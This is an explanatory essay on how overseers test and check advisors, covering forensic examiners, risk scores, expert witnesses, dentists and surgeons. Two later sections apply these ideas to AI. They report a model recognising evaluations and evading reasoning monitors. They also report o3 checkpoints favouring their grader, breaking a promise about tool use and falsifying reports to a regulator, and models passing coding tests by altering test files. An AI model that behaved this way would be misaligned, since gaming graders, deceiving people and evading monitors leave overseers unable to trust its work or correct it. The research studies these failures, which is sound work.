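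Identifications are also less trustworthy when the pairs are more difficult. The agencies wrongly identified one of the lookalikes 15.9 per cent of the time. If examiners erred that often on all false pairs, an identification would be right only about 80 per cent of the time, even if half the pairs were true.

The two percentages are easy to confuse. The National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US Justice Department, misreads the 0.1 per cent from the first study as meaning that examiners were wrong once in every 1,000 times they decided that two prints came from the same source. About 0.2 per cent of those decisions were wrong. That figure depends on the researchers' choice of prints, since about 70 per cent of the pairs in their pool came from the same source. With the same examiners and a smaller share of such pairs, the proportion of wrong identifications could have been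 many times higher.

### What a clean record proves

An examiner who makes no mistakes on a test may still have an error rate above zero, because a fallible person can get through a short test by luck. If her true error rate is p and the cases are independent, her chance of making no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

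(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. An examiner who makes no errors in 100 cases could still have an error rate of up to about 3 per cent. If her rate were higher, she would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors.

In the second fingerprint study, each participant received 80 false pairs. A perfect score on these puts the upper bound on an examiner's false positive rate at nearly 4 per cent, about twenty times the study's average rate. An examiner who wrongly identifies one false pair in a hundred would have a 45 per cent chance of a perfect score. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 false pairs judged without a mistake, or about 38 such tests. This makes the appeals court's request for individual error rates hard to meet. For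 the same reason, Ulery and colleagues could not measure individual examiners' false positive rates with any precision.

The calculation is also valid only if the test cases resemble the cases the advisor will later face. Someone who gets 3,000 easy pairs right may still do badly on pairs that look alike.

### Hiding the test in ordinary work

Most tests of examiners are declared, meaning the examiners know they are being tested. They may take more care than usual, or ask a colleague about a print they would normally handle alone. The presidential panel therefore wanted examiners to tell juries that false positives might be more common in casework than in the studies, whose participants knew they were being tested. The tests can also be too easy. The National Academies quote the president of a company that sells them to laboratories as admitting that "[e]asy tests are favored by the community".

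The studies could also overstate how often examiners make errors in real cases. Volunteers whose answers are anonymous have less at stake than an examiner in a murder case, and the studies left out laboratory safeguards such as a check by a second examiner. Finding out whether the studies overstate or understate errors overall would require testing examiners who don't know they are being tested.

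The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, tests its analysts on cases with known answers without telling them which cases are tests. Hund, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe the program in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. The laboratory first studied how evidence normally arrives in each section. Its quality division then makes up cases, such as a set of fired bullets, and submits them in the usual way. Between 2015 and 2018 it submitted 973 blind samples, and the analysts completed 901. They recognised only 51 as tests, or about one in twenty, though the true number may be somewhat higher if some analysts noticed and kept quiet.

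Thompson and Casarez (2020), in *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, argue that such programs can supply the error rates that judges are told to consider under *Daubert*, and urge other laboratories to copy Houston. But in many laboratories, as Judicature points out, the paperwork reveals which police force sent the evidence, and analysts talk to the investigators before they finish, so a fake case needs a believable crime and someone to take the analysts' calls. Ulery and colleagues thought a blind test would have been ideal for their own study, but hard to arrange where most of the evidence is physical objects.

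Blind testing is also slow. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report that Houston's firearms examiners completed 51 blind cases in five and a half years, deciding, for example, whether two bullets came from the same gun. None of their 570 determinations was unsatisfactory. If each case counts as one trial, a clean record in 51 cases puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 6 per cent. Counting each determination as a trial would give a much lower bound, but determinations from the same case are not independent, because one examiner may have made them from the same few bullets.

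### When the advisor declines to answer

The clean record has another weakness. In 40.3 per cent of the comparisons where the items definitely did or did not come from the same gun, the examiners answered "inconclusive", which the laboratory did not treat as unsatisfactory. The figure was 31 per cent when the gun was the same and 74 per cent when the guns were different. Neuman and colleagues say they expected some inconclusive answers because some of the evidence was poor. But when the guns were different, the examiners gave a definite answer only about a quarter of the time, so they had few chances to be wrong.

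Researchers disagree about how to score such answers. The usual practice is to treat them as correct, by including them in the total number of answers but not among the errors. Some researchers would leave them out altogether, and others count them as potential errors. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, applied each rule to the first fingerprint study and to a study in which 173 firearms examiners compared bullets:

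| Error rate | Inconclusive counts as correct | Inconclusive left out | Inconclusive counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, false positive | 0.1% | 0.2% | 21% |
| Fingerprints, false negative | 7.5% | 14.2% | 55% |
| Bullets, false positive | 0.8% | 1.8% | 58% |
| Bullets, false negative | 3.6% | 4.6% | 25% |

The bullet figures cover only examiners who sometimes ruled out a match because of the fine marks that a particular gun leaves. Others never did so, some perhaps because of laboratory policy. The FBI, for instance, allows examiners to rule out a match on these grounds only if they have a gun of the same make and model. Leaving out inconclusive answers gives examiners who never do this a false positive rate of 100 per cent, because their only remaining answers on bullets from different guns are wrong.

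Each rule can reward the wrong behaviour. If inconclusive answers count as correct, an examiner can achieve a perfect record by rarely answering. One examiner in the first fingerprint study made no false exclusions, but identified only 16 per cent of the true pairs and excluded only 5 per cent of the false ones. Ulery and colleagues call this examiner accurate but ineffective. Leaving inconclusive answers out of the score also rewards examiners for avoiding difficult cases. But if inconclusive answers count as errors, an examiner loses marks for honestly reporting that a smear is unreadable, and so has a reason to guess.

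Luby and Kadane propose to work out how far the answers reflect the examiners and how far they reflect the evidence. They imagine two studies in which eight examiners judge the same four items and a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. In one study, two of the examiners answer "inconclusive" every time and the other six never do, so the examiners seem to be responsible. In the other, all eight find the same item inconclusive, so the item is probably to blame. For real studies, they calculate how much the share of inconclusive answers varies from examiner to examiner and from item to item, and attribute to the examiners the fraction

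r = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance).

For false pairs, r was 15.5 per cent in the fingerprint study and 74 per cent in the bullet study. Counting that share of the inconclusive answers as errors gives a false positive rate of roughly 3 per cent for fingerprints and 43 per cent for bullets. Firearms examiners thus appear to disagree much more about when the evidence is good enough, although the bullets in their study may have been more alike in difficulty than the fingerprints.

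The method detects excessive caution through disagreement. If everyone in a laboratory is too cautious, they will all give the same inconclusive answers, and the calculation will attribute those answers to the evidence. Luby and Kadane accept that the method can give counterintuitive results.

For many purposes an overseer does not need to decide whether an inconclusive answer is an error. A table like the one from the second fingerprint study, which lists every answer separately for true and false pairs, gives a court more information than any single error rate. It can also show that "inconclusive" is evidence. In the bullet study, about a third of all answers concerned bullets from the same gun, but only 14 per cent of the answers that were not definite did. A juror who ignores an "inconclusive" may be unfair to the defendant, because in that study the answer made it more likely that the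 bullets came from different guns.

### Testing risk scores

A risk score such as COMPAS, which the judge consulted before sentencing Loomis, places people on a scale rather than predicting whether each person will reoffend. Researchers therefore need ways to measure how well it works other than counting correct predictions. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on such tools in criminal courts.

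The share of correct predictions can be very misleading. If fewer than 5 per cent of people reoffend, a program that predicts that nobody will is right more than 95 per cent of the time but useless. The share also depends on the line between low and high risk. A lower line catches more people who reoffend, but also labels more people who don't as high risk. Whoever chooses the line has to decide how many people they are willing to wrongly label high risk to catch one more who will reoffend, and they can't decide that from data alone.

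Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve, or AUC, which does not depend on where the line is drawn. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score that always ranks such pairs correctly gives 1.

One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite covered six tools for decisions before trial, including COMPAS, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Another covered nine tools used in sentencing and found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, that range narrowed to between 0.57 and 0.75. A typical tool thus ranks such a pair correctly about two times in three, which is clearly better than chance but leaves a judge with a lot of uncertainty about the defendant.

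A good AUC also does not show that the probabilities are right. Suppose a program reports half of each defendant's true risk. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a defendant rated at 20 per cent actually has a 40 per cent risk. The program lacks calibration. When a tool is calibrated, about 20 per cent of the people it rates at 20 per cent risk reoffend. Judges decide about one defendant at a time, so they need calibration at least as much as a good ranking. Yet Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report it.

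Separate figures for different groups can also show that a tool passes one test of fairness and fails another. A company and its critic can then both report the results truthfully and still disagree about whether the tool is fair, which helps to explain the dispute between Northpointe and ProPublica over COMPAS. Take two invented groups of 100 people. In the first, 50 people reoffend, and a tool labels 50 as high risk, 30 of them correctly. In the second, 20 reoffend, and the tool labels 20 as high risk, 12 of them correctly. In both groups, the label is right 60 per cent of the time and the tool identifies 60 per cent of those who reoffend. But it wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people who did not reoffend in the first group (40 per cent) and only 8 of the 80 in the second (10 per cent). When groups reoffend at different rates, no realistic tool can make the label equally reliable for both groups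 and also give them equal rates of both kinds of error.

### Outcomes nobody sees

All these measures require knowing what happened, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes are known only for people someone chose to release.

It is risky for researchers to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, because judges notice things that are not in the data, such as a gang tattoo or a sincere apology. Suppose two men have the same age, charges and record, and the judge detains one because he threatened a witness in the corridor. The released man's good behaviour is then a poor guide to what the detained man would have done. A study that treats them as equivalent will underestimate the risk posed by the people in jail.

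Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) dealt with part of the problem. Kleinberg's team studied bail decisions in a place where judges receive cases at random and some judges are much more lenient than others. The lenient judges release many defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, which shows how such defendants behave when free. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain, the researchers could only try a range of assumptions and see whether their conclusions changed.

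Recorded outcomes can be wrong as well as missing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies that measure missed court dates more than those that measure arrests, because a court usually knows who failed to turn up. Medicine also has selective labels. Doctors usually take a biopsy when a scan looks suspicious, so tumours that everyone overlooked may be missing from the data or appear only much later. A regulator that tests an X-ray program only on images that led to a biopsy will learn little about how often the program misses tumours that radiologists also missed.

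### AI models that recognise a test

AI systems make some of this easier. A developer can give a model 30,000 test cases, and if it makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is about 0.01 per cent. Copies of the same model are also identical, so the developer need not worry that one is much worse than the rest, as one fingerprint examiner was. But 30,000 rewordings of ten situations are closer to ten cases than to 30,000. And a model with an error rate of 0.01 per cent still makes 100 errors a day if it handles a million daily requests.

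The difference between declared and blind tests matters for AI too, because a model may work out from the material that it is being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), quotes OpenAI's report on its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

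These signs make good results weaker evidence, because a model that behaves well only during tests would also produce them. They do not show that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. A conscientious examiner who spotted one of Houston's fake cases would handle it like any other, and a model might do the same. How much the evidence weakens depends on what the test measures. Recognising a mathematics problem as a test does not help a model solve it, though a model could deliberately do badly. But if the test is whether a model will switch off a safeguard when it gets the chance, recognising the test may change the result completely.

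Houston's solution should in one way be easier to apply to AI. Ulery and colleagues thought laboratories could slip test cases into ordinary work more easily if all their casework were electronic, and a language model's work already is. With customers' permission, a developer can copy real requests and mix in a few whose answers it knows. Tests of dangerous behaviour are harder to hide. Testers don't want to risk an untested model damaging a real hospital's records, so they have to build an imitation hospital, and a capable model may notice that patients' names repeat or that no one replies to emails.

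Testers also struggle to measure how often a model detects a fake case. Houston's analysts could tell the quality division when they spotted one. With a model, testers mostly have to search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and the leading systems increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. A count of these remarks is therefore only a minimum, and if it falls from one model to the next, the newer model may still detect fake cases as often but no longer mention it.

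## Finding out what the advisor is rewarded for

An advisor who does well on a test may still give different advice when the person paying for it has a stake in the answer. American courts have long worried about this with expert witnesses, because each side in a lawsuit usually hires its own.

### Experts who lean towards their side

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the method. The researchers offered the experts free training in two tools for assessing sex offenders if they would return a few weeks later for paid work on case files. When they did, a lawyer spent 15 minutes introducing the case, telling half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the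 defence. All of them then scored the same set of old files, for $100 a file. Only four guessed that the case was invented.

One of the tools, the PCL-R, rates psychopathic traits such as lack of remorse on a scale up to 40, and a score of 30 is the usual threshold for psychopathy. On all three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average. Their scores on the Static-99, which relies mostly on recorded facts such as earlier convictions, were also higher, but by less. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* attributes the difference to the greater judgement the PCL-R requires.

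The effects in the experiment ranged up to d = 0.85. This statistic compares the gap between two averages with the ordinary variation among people in the same group:

d = (prosecution average − defence average) / standard deviation within a group.

A three-point gap between the sides matters more if experts on the same side rarely differ by more than two points than if they often differ by ten. If the scores on each side follow a bell curve with the same spread, d = 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert gives a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time. Without bias, the figure would be 50 per cent.

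A court usually hears one expert from each side, so the study also compared every possible pair of prosecution and defence experts. In 29 per cent of pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large, in that direction, in fewer than 3 per cent of pairs.

Similar gaps occur in real cases. In trials over whether to confine sex offenders, prosecution experts gave PCL-R scores averaging about 24, while defence experts gave the same people about 18, according to Palo Alto University. Real cases cannot show why the scores differ, because lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way, as Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*. If prosecutors keep hiring psychologists they know always score high, a gap can appear without any psychologist changing her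 scores.

The experiment ruled out this explanation by assigning experts to sides at random. Habitually high scorers were as likely to work for the defence as for the prosecution, so the gap must come almost entirely from which side the experts believed they were working for. This gap was only half the size of the one in real trials. The remaining difference may come from lawyers' choice of experts, or from experts spending months with a legal team rather than 15 minutes with one lawyer. The comparison is rough because the case files were different.

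Not every expert in the experiment showed the bias, and it may depend on the evidence. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises a study by McAuliff and Arter (2016), which randomly assigned 100 specialists in witness suggestibility to one side of an invented child abuse case. When the police interview with the child was full of leading questions, the specialists planned to stress much the same points whichever side had hired them. When the interview was reasonably good, they planned to stress points that favoured their own side, but their side still had no significant effect on how accurate they thought the child was. An expert can therefore form an unbiased opinion but give the jury a slanted selection of the reasons for it.

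Asking experts about their own bias does not help much. After the deception was over, Murrie's team sent the participants their scores to compare with everyone else's. The participants still thought other people were at risk of bias. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. A court learns more by asking who is paying an expert and which side she usually works for. Palo Alto University suggests that psychologists keep a record of their average scores for each side. If an expert's scores were consistently higher when she worked for the prosecution, a lawyer could question her about it in court, although the scores may be higher because prosecutors send her more dangerous people.

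### Advisors who sell the treatment

A surgeon who earns more by operating has a financial incentive to recommend surgery to every patient. Because medical care is often a credence good, the patient may never find out that an operation was unnecessary.

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one test patient to 180 randomly chosen Swiss dentists. He had slight decay, only in the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against a filling for such decay, and four dentists who helped with the study agreed. At each visit, the patient showed the dentist the same X-ray, had an examination and asked for a recommendation and a cost estimate.

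Fifty of the 180, or 28 per cent, recommended at least one filling. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, about $550. Some wanted to fill one tooth and others six, and together they named at least 13 different teeth.

Some of these dentists may have been mistaken rather than greedy, as their wide disagreement about which teeth to fill suggests. But dentists who could offer an earlier appointment recommended unnecessary fillings more often. Each extra day of waiting time reduced the chance of such a recommendation by more than a percentage point. This is consistent with dentists looking for work to fill free appointments, though it's also possible that bad dentists have fewer patients. The experiment could not measure undertreatment, because leaving a patient with a serious problem untreated would have been unethical.

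The test patient told some dentists that he had also sent his X-ray to a website for a diagnosis, but this made no significant difference to their recommendations. Gottschalk and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Currie and others in Chinese hospitals, where doctors received a share of the money patients spent on drugs. Healthy test patients who complained of flu symptoms there got antibiotics 64 per cent of the time, but only 39 per cent if they showed that they knew about inappropriate antibiotic use. A patient can learn a general rule about antibiotics from a leaflet, but not whether his own tooth needs a filling.

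### Doctors as patients

If patients are easy to overtreat because they lack medical knowledge, doctors should receive better care when they are patients themselves. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) tested this on births in California and Texas. American doctors and hospitals usually earn more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth, and the difference for the doctor is a few hundred dollars.

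Their model shows how money and knowledge interact. Each patient has some level of need for a caesarean, z, and the operation is medically right if z is at or above a threshold z̄. The doctor knows z but isn't sure whether the patient does. She believes that the patient is informed with probability q. An uninformed patient accepts whatever she recommends, so recommending a caesarean earns her the extra profit π. An informed patient accepts only the right treatment, so bad advice earns nothing and annoys the patient, more so the further z is from the threshold. In the simplest version, where annoyance grows in a straight line and counts in the same units as money, the doctor recommends a caesarean whenever

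z ≥ z̄ − (1 − q)π / 2q.

When π is above zero, the doctor recommends operations to some patients who do not need them. Her threshold for recommending one falls by about 0.06π if she thinks nine in ten patients are informed, and by 4.5π if she thinks one in ten are. If caesareans lose her money, π is negative and she recommends too few. The model leaves out conscience by assuming that misleading an uninformed patient has no downside for the doctor, so it probably overstates how far a real doctor would go.

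Consistent with this pattern, mothers who were doctors were 7 to 9 per cent less likely to have a caesarean than other highly educated mothers. The whole difference came from operations chosen after labour had begun, when medical guidelines are often vague and the patient can't get a second opinion elsewhere. Mothers in the most relevant medical specialties had the fewest caesareans, and mothers who were doctors also had fewer complications, as did their babies.

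Mothers who are doctors may differ from other mothers in many ways, such as whom they choose to deliver their babies or how they feel about surgery. Johnson and Rehavi therefore also looked at Californian hospitals owned by a health insurer. These hospitals bear the cost of a caesarean themselves, and nearly all their doctors are salaried. Other mothers had fewer caesareans there than in ordinary hospitals, but mothers who were doctors had the same rate in both. A general dislike of surgery does not easily explain that result, but informed patients refusing unnecessary operations would.

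Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2019) found much less benefit from being informed. They compared doctors with other patients in the American military health system, across a range of treatments that medical evidence either supports or discourages, and found that the doctors received only slightly better care. The medical news site MDedge quotes their suggestion that patients "remain generally deferential", even when they are almost fully informed. The two results may be compatible, because many military doctors are on a salary, and in Johnson and Rehavi's data the patient's knowledge mattered most where the doctor gained from operating. If even doctors often do what their own doctor recommends, a week of reading is unlikely to protect other patients.

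### Changing what the advisor gains

An overseer who can't match the advisor's knowledge may still be able to change the advisor's incentives. Competition, the usual remedy in other markets, works badly when buyers can't judge what they are getting. In the Swiss experiment, more dentists nearby did not reduce unnecessary recommendations. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) found that sellers in a laboratory market cheated customers more when they competed on price than when prices were fixed.

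Courts can appoint a neutral expert so that neither side hires her. According to Robertson's *Blind expertise*, this raises legitimate concerns about accuracy and has never caught on in the American system. A neutral expert can still be wrong, or belong to one camp in a scientific dispute, and the jury may trust her more because she has no client.

Robertson proposes that each side keep commissioning its own experts, but without the experts knowing which side hired them. A litigant asks an intermediary for an opinion, and the intermediary chooses a qualified expert, pays her and sends her the file. Murrie's experiment gives good reason to think this would work, because his two groups differed only in whom they believed they were working for. An expert who doesn't know which side hired her has no side to favour, unless the file reveals it.

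The direct evidence on blinded experts is about whether they persuade jurors, not whether they are more accurate. Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, to find out whether they would trust blinded experts more. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* reports that blinded experts had earlier won more votes for the side that used them. In its own mock jury deliberations, people found blinded experts more credible. In a criminal trial, a blinded expert made an acquittal more likely when the defence used one, but did not help the prosecution in the same way. Litigants would therefore have a reason to use blinded experts voluntarily, which they don't have with court-appointed experts.

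Blinding does not stop litigants from shopping around for a favourable opinion. Suppose three experts in ten would support a weak claim. A litigant who orders one blinded opinion has a 30 per cent chance of a favourable one. If he can order three and show the jury only the best, the chance rises to about 66 per cent. The jury would then see an impartial expert whose view is still a misleading sample of expert opinion, so the court needs to know how many opinions the litigant ordered.

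In medicine, the obvious reform is to have one person diagnose and another treat. A dentist who only examined teeth would gain nothing by finding decay. The evidence Gottschalk and colleagues gathered comes from prescribing. In another experiment in Chinese hospitals, Lu (2014) had some patients say they would buy their drugs elsewhere, so that the doctor would earn nothing from the sale. Doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients than for uninsured ones, but only when they expected a share of the proceeds.

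Separation makes the patient pay for two appointments and is impractical during labour. A surgeon who has examined the patient personally may also notice things that a report leaves out. Paying doctors a salary avoids these problems, but a hospital that loses money on caesareans has a reason to perform too few, and going without a needed caesarean does more harm than getting an unnecessary filling. It would seem better to reward advisors for good results, which are what patients want.

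### When the results are the reward

New York State tried something close to this. From 1990 it published death rates after coronary bypass surgery, first for hospitals and soon for individual surgeons. Surgeons were not paid according to these rates, but a bad figure could damage a career. To be fair to those who took difficult cases, the state estimated each patient's risk from recorded facts such as age and heart function, and calculated

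published rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × statewide death rate.

*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan and colleagues, 1994) reported that the risk-adjusted death rate fell from 4.17 per cent in 1989 to 2.45 per cent in 1992. Better surgery could explain the fall, but so could surgeons turning away patients who were sicker than the risk adjustment accounted for.

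Suppose a surgeon has operated on 100 patients, of whom two were expected to die and two did. The state's average death rate is 2 per cent, and so is her published rate. Her next patient has a 50 per cent chance of dying without surgery and a 30 per cent chance with it, but the formula misses part of his illness and puts his surgical risk at 10 per cent. Operating is clearly right for him, but it adds an average of 0.3 deaths to her record and only 0.1 to the number the state allows for. Her published rate would rise to about 2.2 per cent on average, so she may be tempted to refuse him. If the formula had put his risk at 30 per cent, her published rate would stay the same on average, though a cautious surgeon might still worry about one visible death.

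Researchers disagree about how often surgeons gave in to this temptation. Peterson and colleagues (1998) studied elderly patients in New York and found no sign that more of them had to leave the state for surgery. They also found that deaths after bypass operations fell faster there than nationally. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared New York and Pennsylvania, which also published such figures, with other states. They concluded that surgeons and hospitals had selected healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up with worse results.

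The studies cover different years and patients, and neither could observe a surgeon deciding to refuse someone. Dranove's team had the better method for detecting harm because they included heart patients who never had the operation. The published rates could not have shown harm to patients whom every surgeon refused, because those patients were not counted in any surgeon's figures. An overseer who rewards an advisor for a measured result therefore needs a second measure, one the advisor is not rewarded for, to check whether the first still means what it used to.

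### AI models and their graders

Developers of AI systems set rewards deliberately. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader is often an automatic program, such as one that runs tests on the model's code. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what users and the developer want. It may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and provide that, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, the two kinds of model act alike, so a developer can't tell them apart by watching them.

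Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them much as Murrie separated allegiance from honest opinion. They kept the task the same and changed what the model believed about who wanted what. To do this, they trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the grader's preferences as established facts. A model that was simply told what the grader wants might suspect a test. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the model could not just copy an example.

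Early attempts failed for an instructive reason. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law required a certain style of code. It reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. A model that learns only what the grader likes may similarly assume that users like it too. So the researchers put the two in conflict. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference

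(rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when users prefer f).

A positive number means that the grader's preference has more influence than the users'. For most comparisons, the researchers used a logarithmic version of the measure so that styles already very common or very rare would not distort the result. They tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

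They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a single training run that aimed to increase capability and included no safety training. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and European law. When two of the others conflicted, such as users and leadership, little changed, so it is unlikely that the later versions were just more easily influenced by the documents. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

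The researchers also tested something more serious than quotation marks. A supervisor made the model promise not to use a file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the opposite. They broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
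|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise close to 87 per cent of the time even before learning anything from the documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing therefore barely changed its behaviour, while learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep the promise. In a second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, the late version again responded much more than the early one to what the grader supposedly rewards.

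Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to favour the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by altering the test files. In one, a modified version of the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average difference in favour of the grader on short Python problems was 86 percentage points for one style of code, up from 33 in the original model. In the other, based on Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points.

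These results come from a single training run of an older model, mostly on short coding tasks, and OpenAI did not release these versions of o3 to the public. The extra training on documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked. Højmark and colleagues warn that if the method finds nothing in a new model, the documents may have failed to implant the beliefs, and that more capable models might recognise that the beliefs were implanted. The growth between early and late versions is the strongest evidence, because both were trained on the same documents.

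If the finding holds more widely, it suggests one reason a model might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. Further training may not help, since it could teach the model more about what graders want without changing why it behaves well.

Robertson's remedy is hard to apply to AI. An intermediary can keep a psychologist from learning who hired her, but training works by letting rewards shape the model, so a developer cannot hide from the model what those rewards favour. Unlike patients and courts, developers can change the reward. But they can reward only what a grader can detect, and on tasks where the model is more capable than its grader, they may be rewarding the appearance of a good answer.

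## Getting a second opinion

An overseer who suspects that an advisor's answer depends on who is paying can ask another advisor. Patients take their scans to a second hospital, and many breast screening programmes have two people read every X-ray. A second advisor can also catch honest mistakes if she does not tend to make the same ones.

### How often second opinions differ

*Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies of patients who sought a second opinion themselves. In two of the studies, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50 and 57 per cent of cases and changed it in 13 and 15 per cent. In a study of surgical cancer patients, 68 per cent got identical advice from both doctors and 16 per cent got advice with major differences. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) covers 60 publications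 on cancer and cites rates of change in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis from 12 to 69 per cent.

A range that wide is of little use to a patient deciding whether to seek a second opinion. It is wide partly because researchers count different things. One American study in Jahanzeb's review counted only disagreements that affected the care of breast patients, and found them in 11 per cent of 1,970 cases. Another counted any disagreement about the breast images of 147 women who had no cancer diagnosis, and found disagreement on 47 per cent of the lesions.

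The same result can appear as two very different percentages. Greenfield and colleagues report that disagreements could have had a major impact on patients in up to 58 per cent of cases. That figure comes from a Dutch study of 188 people with lung cancer, in which 53 of the 91 disagreements were that serious. Jahanzeb reports the same result as 28 per cent, which is 53 divided by all 188 patients. Someone with lung cancer deciding whether to see another doctor needs the lower figure.

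The patients differ too. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* (Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen, 2020) followed 173 people at a Dutch hospital clinic, most of whom complained of tiredness or pain. Only 15 per cent had a diagnosis when they arrived. The clinic made a new diagnosis in 13 per cent, but 21 of those 23 patients had no earlier diagnosis to correct.

### Why a changed opinion need not be better

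According to Greenfield and colleagues, people who seek second opinions tend to be better educated and wealthier than other patients, and many are unhappy with their first doctor. A patient whose doctor gave a clear and convincing diagnosis has less reason to seek a second opinion, so the published rates of disagreement probably overstate how often a second doctor would contradict the first for patients in general.

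Patients usually like the second opinion, and in an Israeli survey 91 per cent preferred it to the first. But patients who cannot judge the first doctor's reasons cannot judge the second's either, and they may prefer the second opinion because second doctors often spend more time listening. In a study of neurology patients, satisfaction fell back to its original level within two years.

Sometimes a second opinion seems to repeat a bias. Jahanzeb describes a survey of 238 men with prostate cancer who were advised by urologists, the doctors who perform prostate surgery. Recommendations for surgery rose from 71 per cent at the first opinion to 91 per cent at the second, even though some of the men had low-risk disease.

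For *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* (2023), Lipitz-Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues had specialists review the cases of 120 patients who had come to Memorial Sloan Kettering, a large cancer hospital in New York, for a second opinion. The reviewers expected 42 of them to do better as a result and two to do worse, including one who bled from a tumour while waiting. For 21 of the 42, the second opinion meant less surgery or none, and for six it meant more. All 42 could expect fewer complications or side effects, but only 11 a better prognosis.

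However, the reviewers worked for the hospital whose advice they were judging. They also estimated what would happen to a typical patient instead of checking what had happened to these patients. Burger and colleagues did check outcomes at their clinic, which started a new treatment for 56 per cent of patients, but only 19 per cent of all patients had a main complaint that improved or went away after a new treatment. The share helped by a new treatment could be higher, because the records often did not show how a treatment had turned out, or lower, because some of these patients would have recovered anyway.

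### When researchers know the right answer

To test whether second opinions are more accurate, researchers need reference diagnoses to compare them with. Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, used the diagnoses that three experienced specialists had agreed on for 240 breast biopsies. Working alone, 115 American pathologists each sorted 60 of these biopsies into four categories, from harmless to invasive cancer. The researchers then simulated second opinions by combining these answers. If two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis stood, and if they disagreed, a third pathologist's answer settled it.

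Pathologists working alone misread 24.7 per cent of breast biopsies. With a second opinion on every case, the error rate fell to 18.1 per cent. Among pathologists who read at least ten breast biopsies a week, it fell from 21.5 to 14.3 per cent. These rates are higher than in ordinary practice because the researchers chose many difficult cases. The specialists who supplied the reference answers could also have been wrong.

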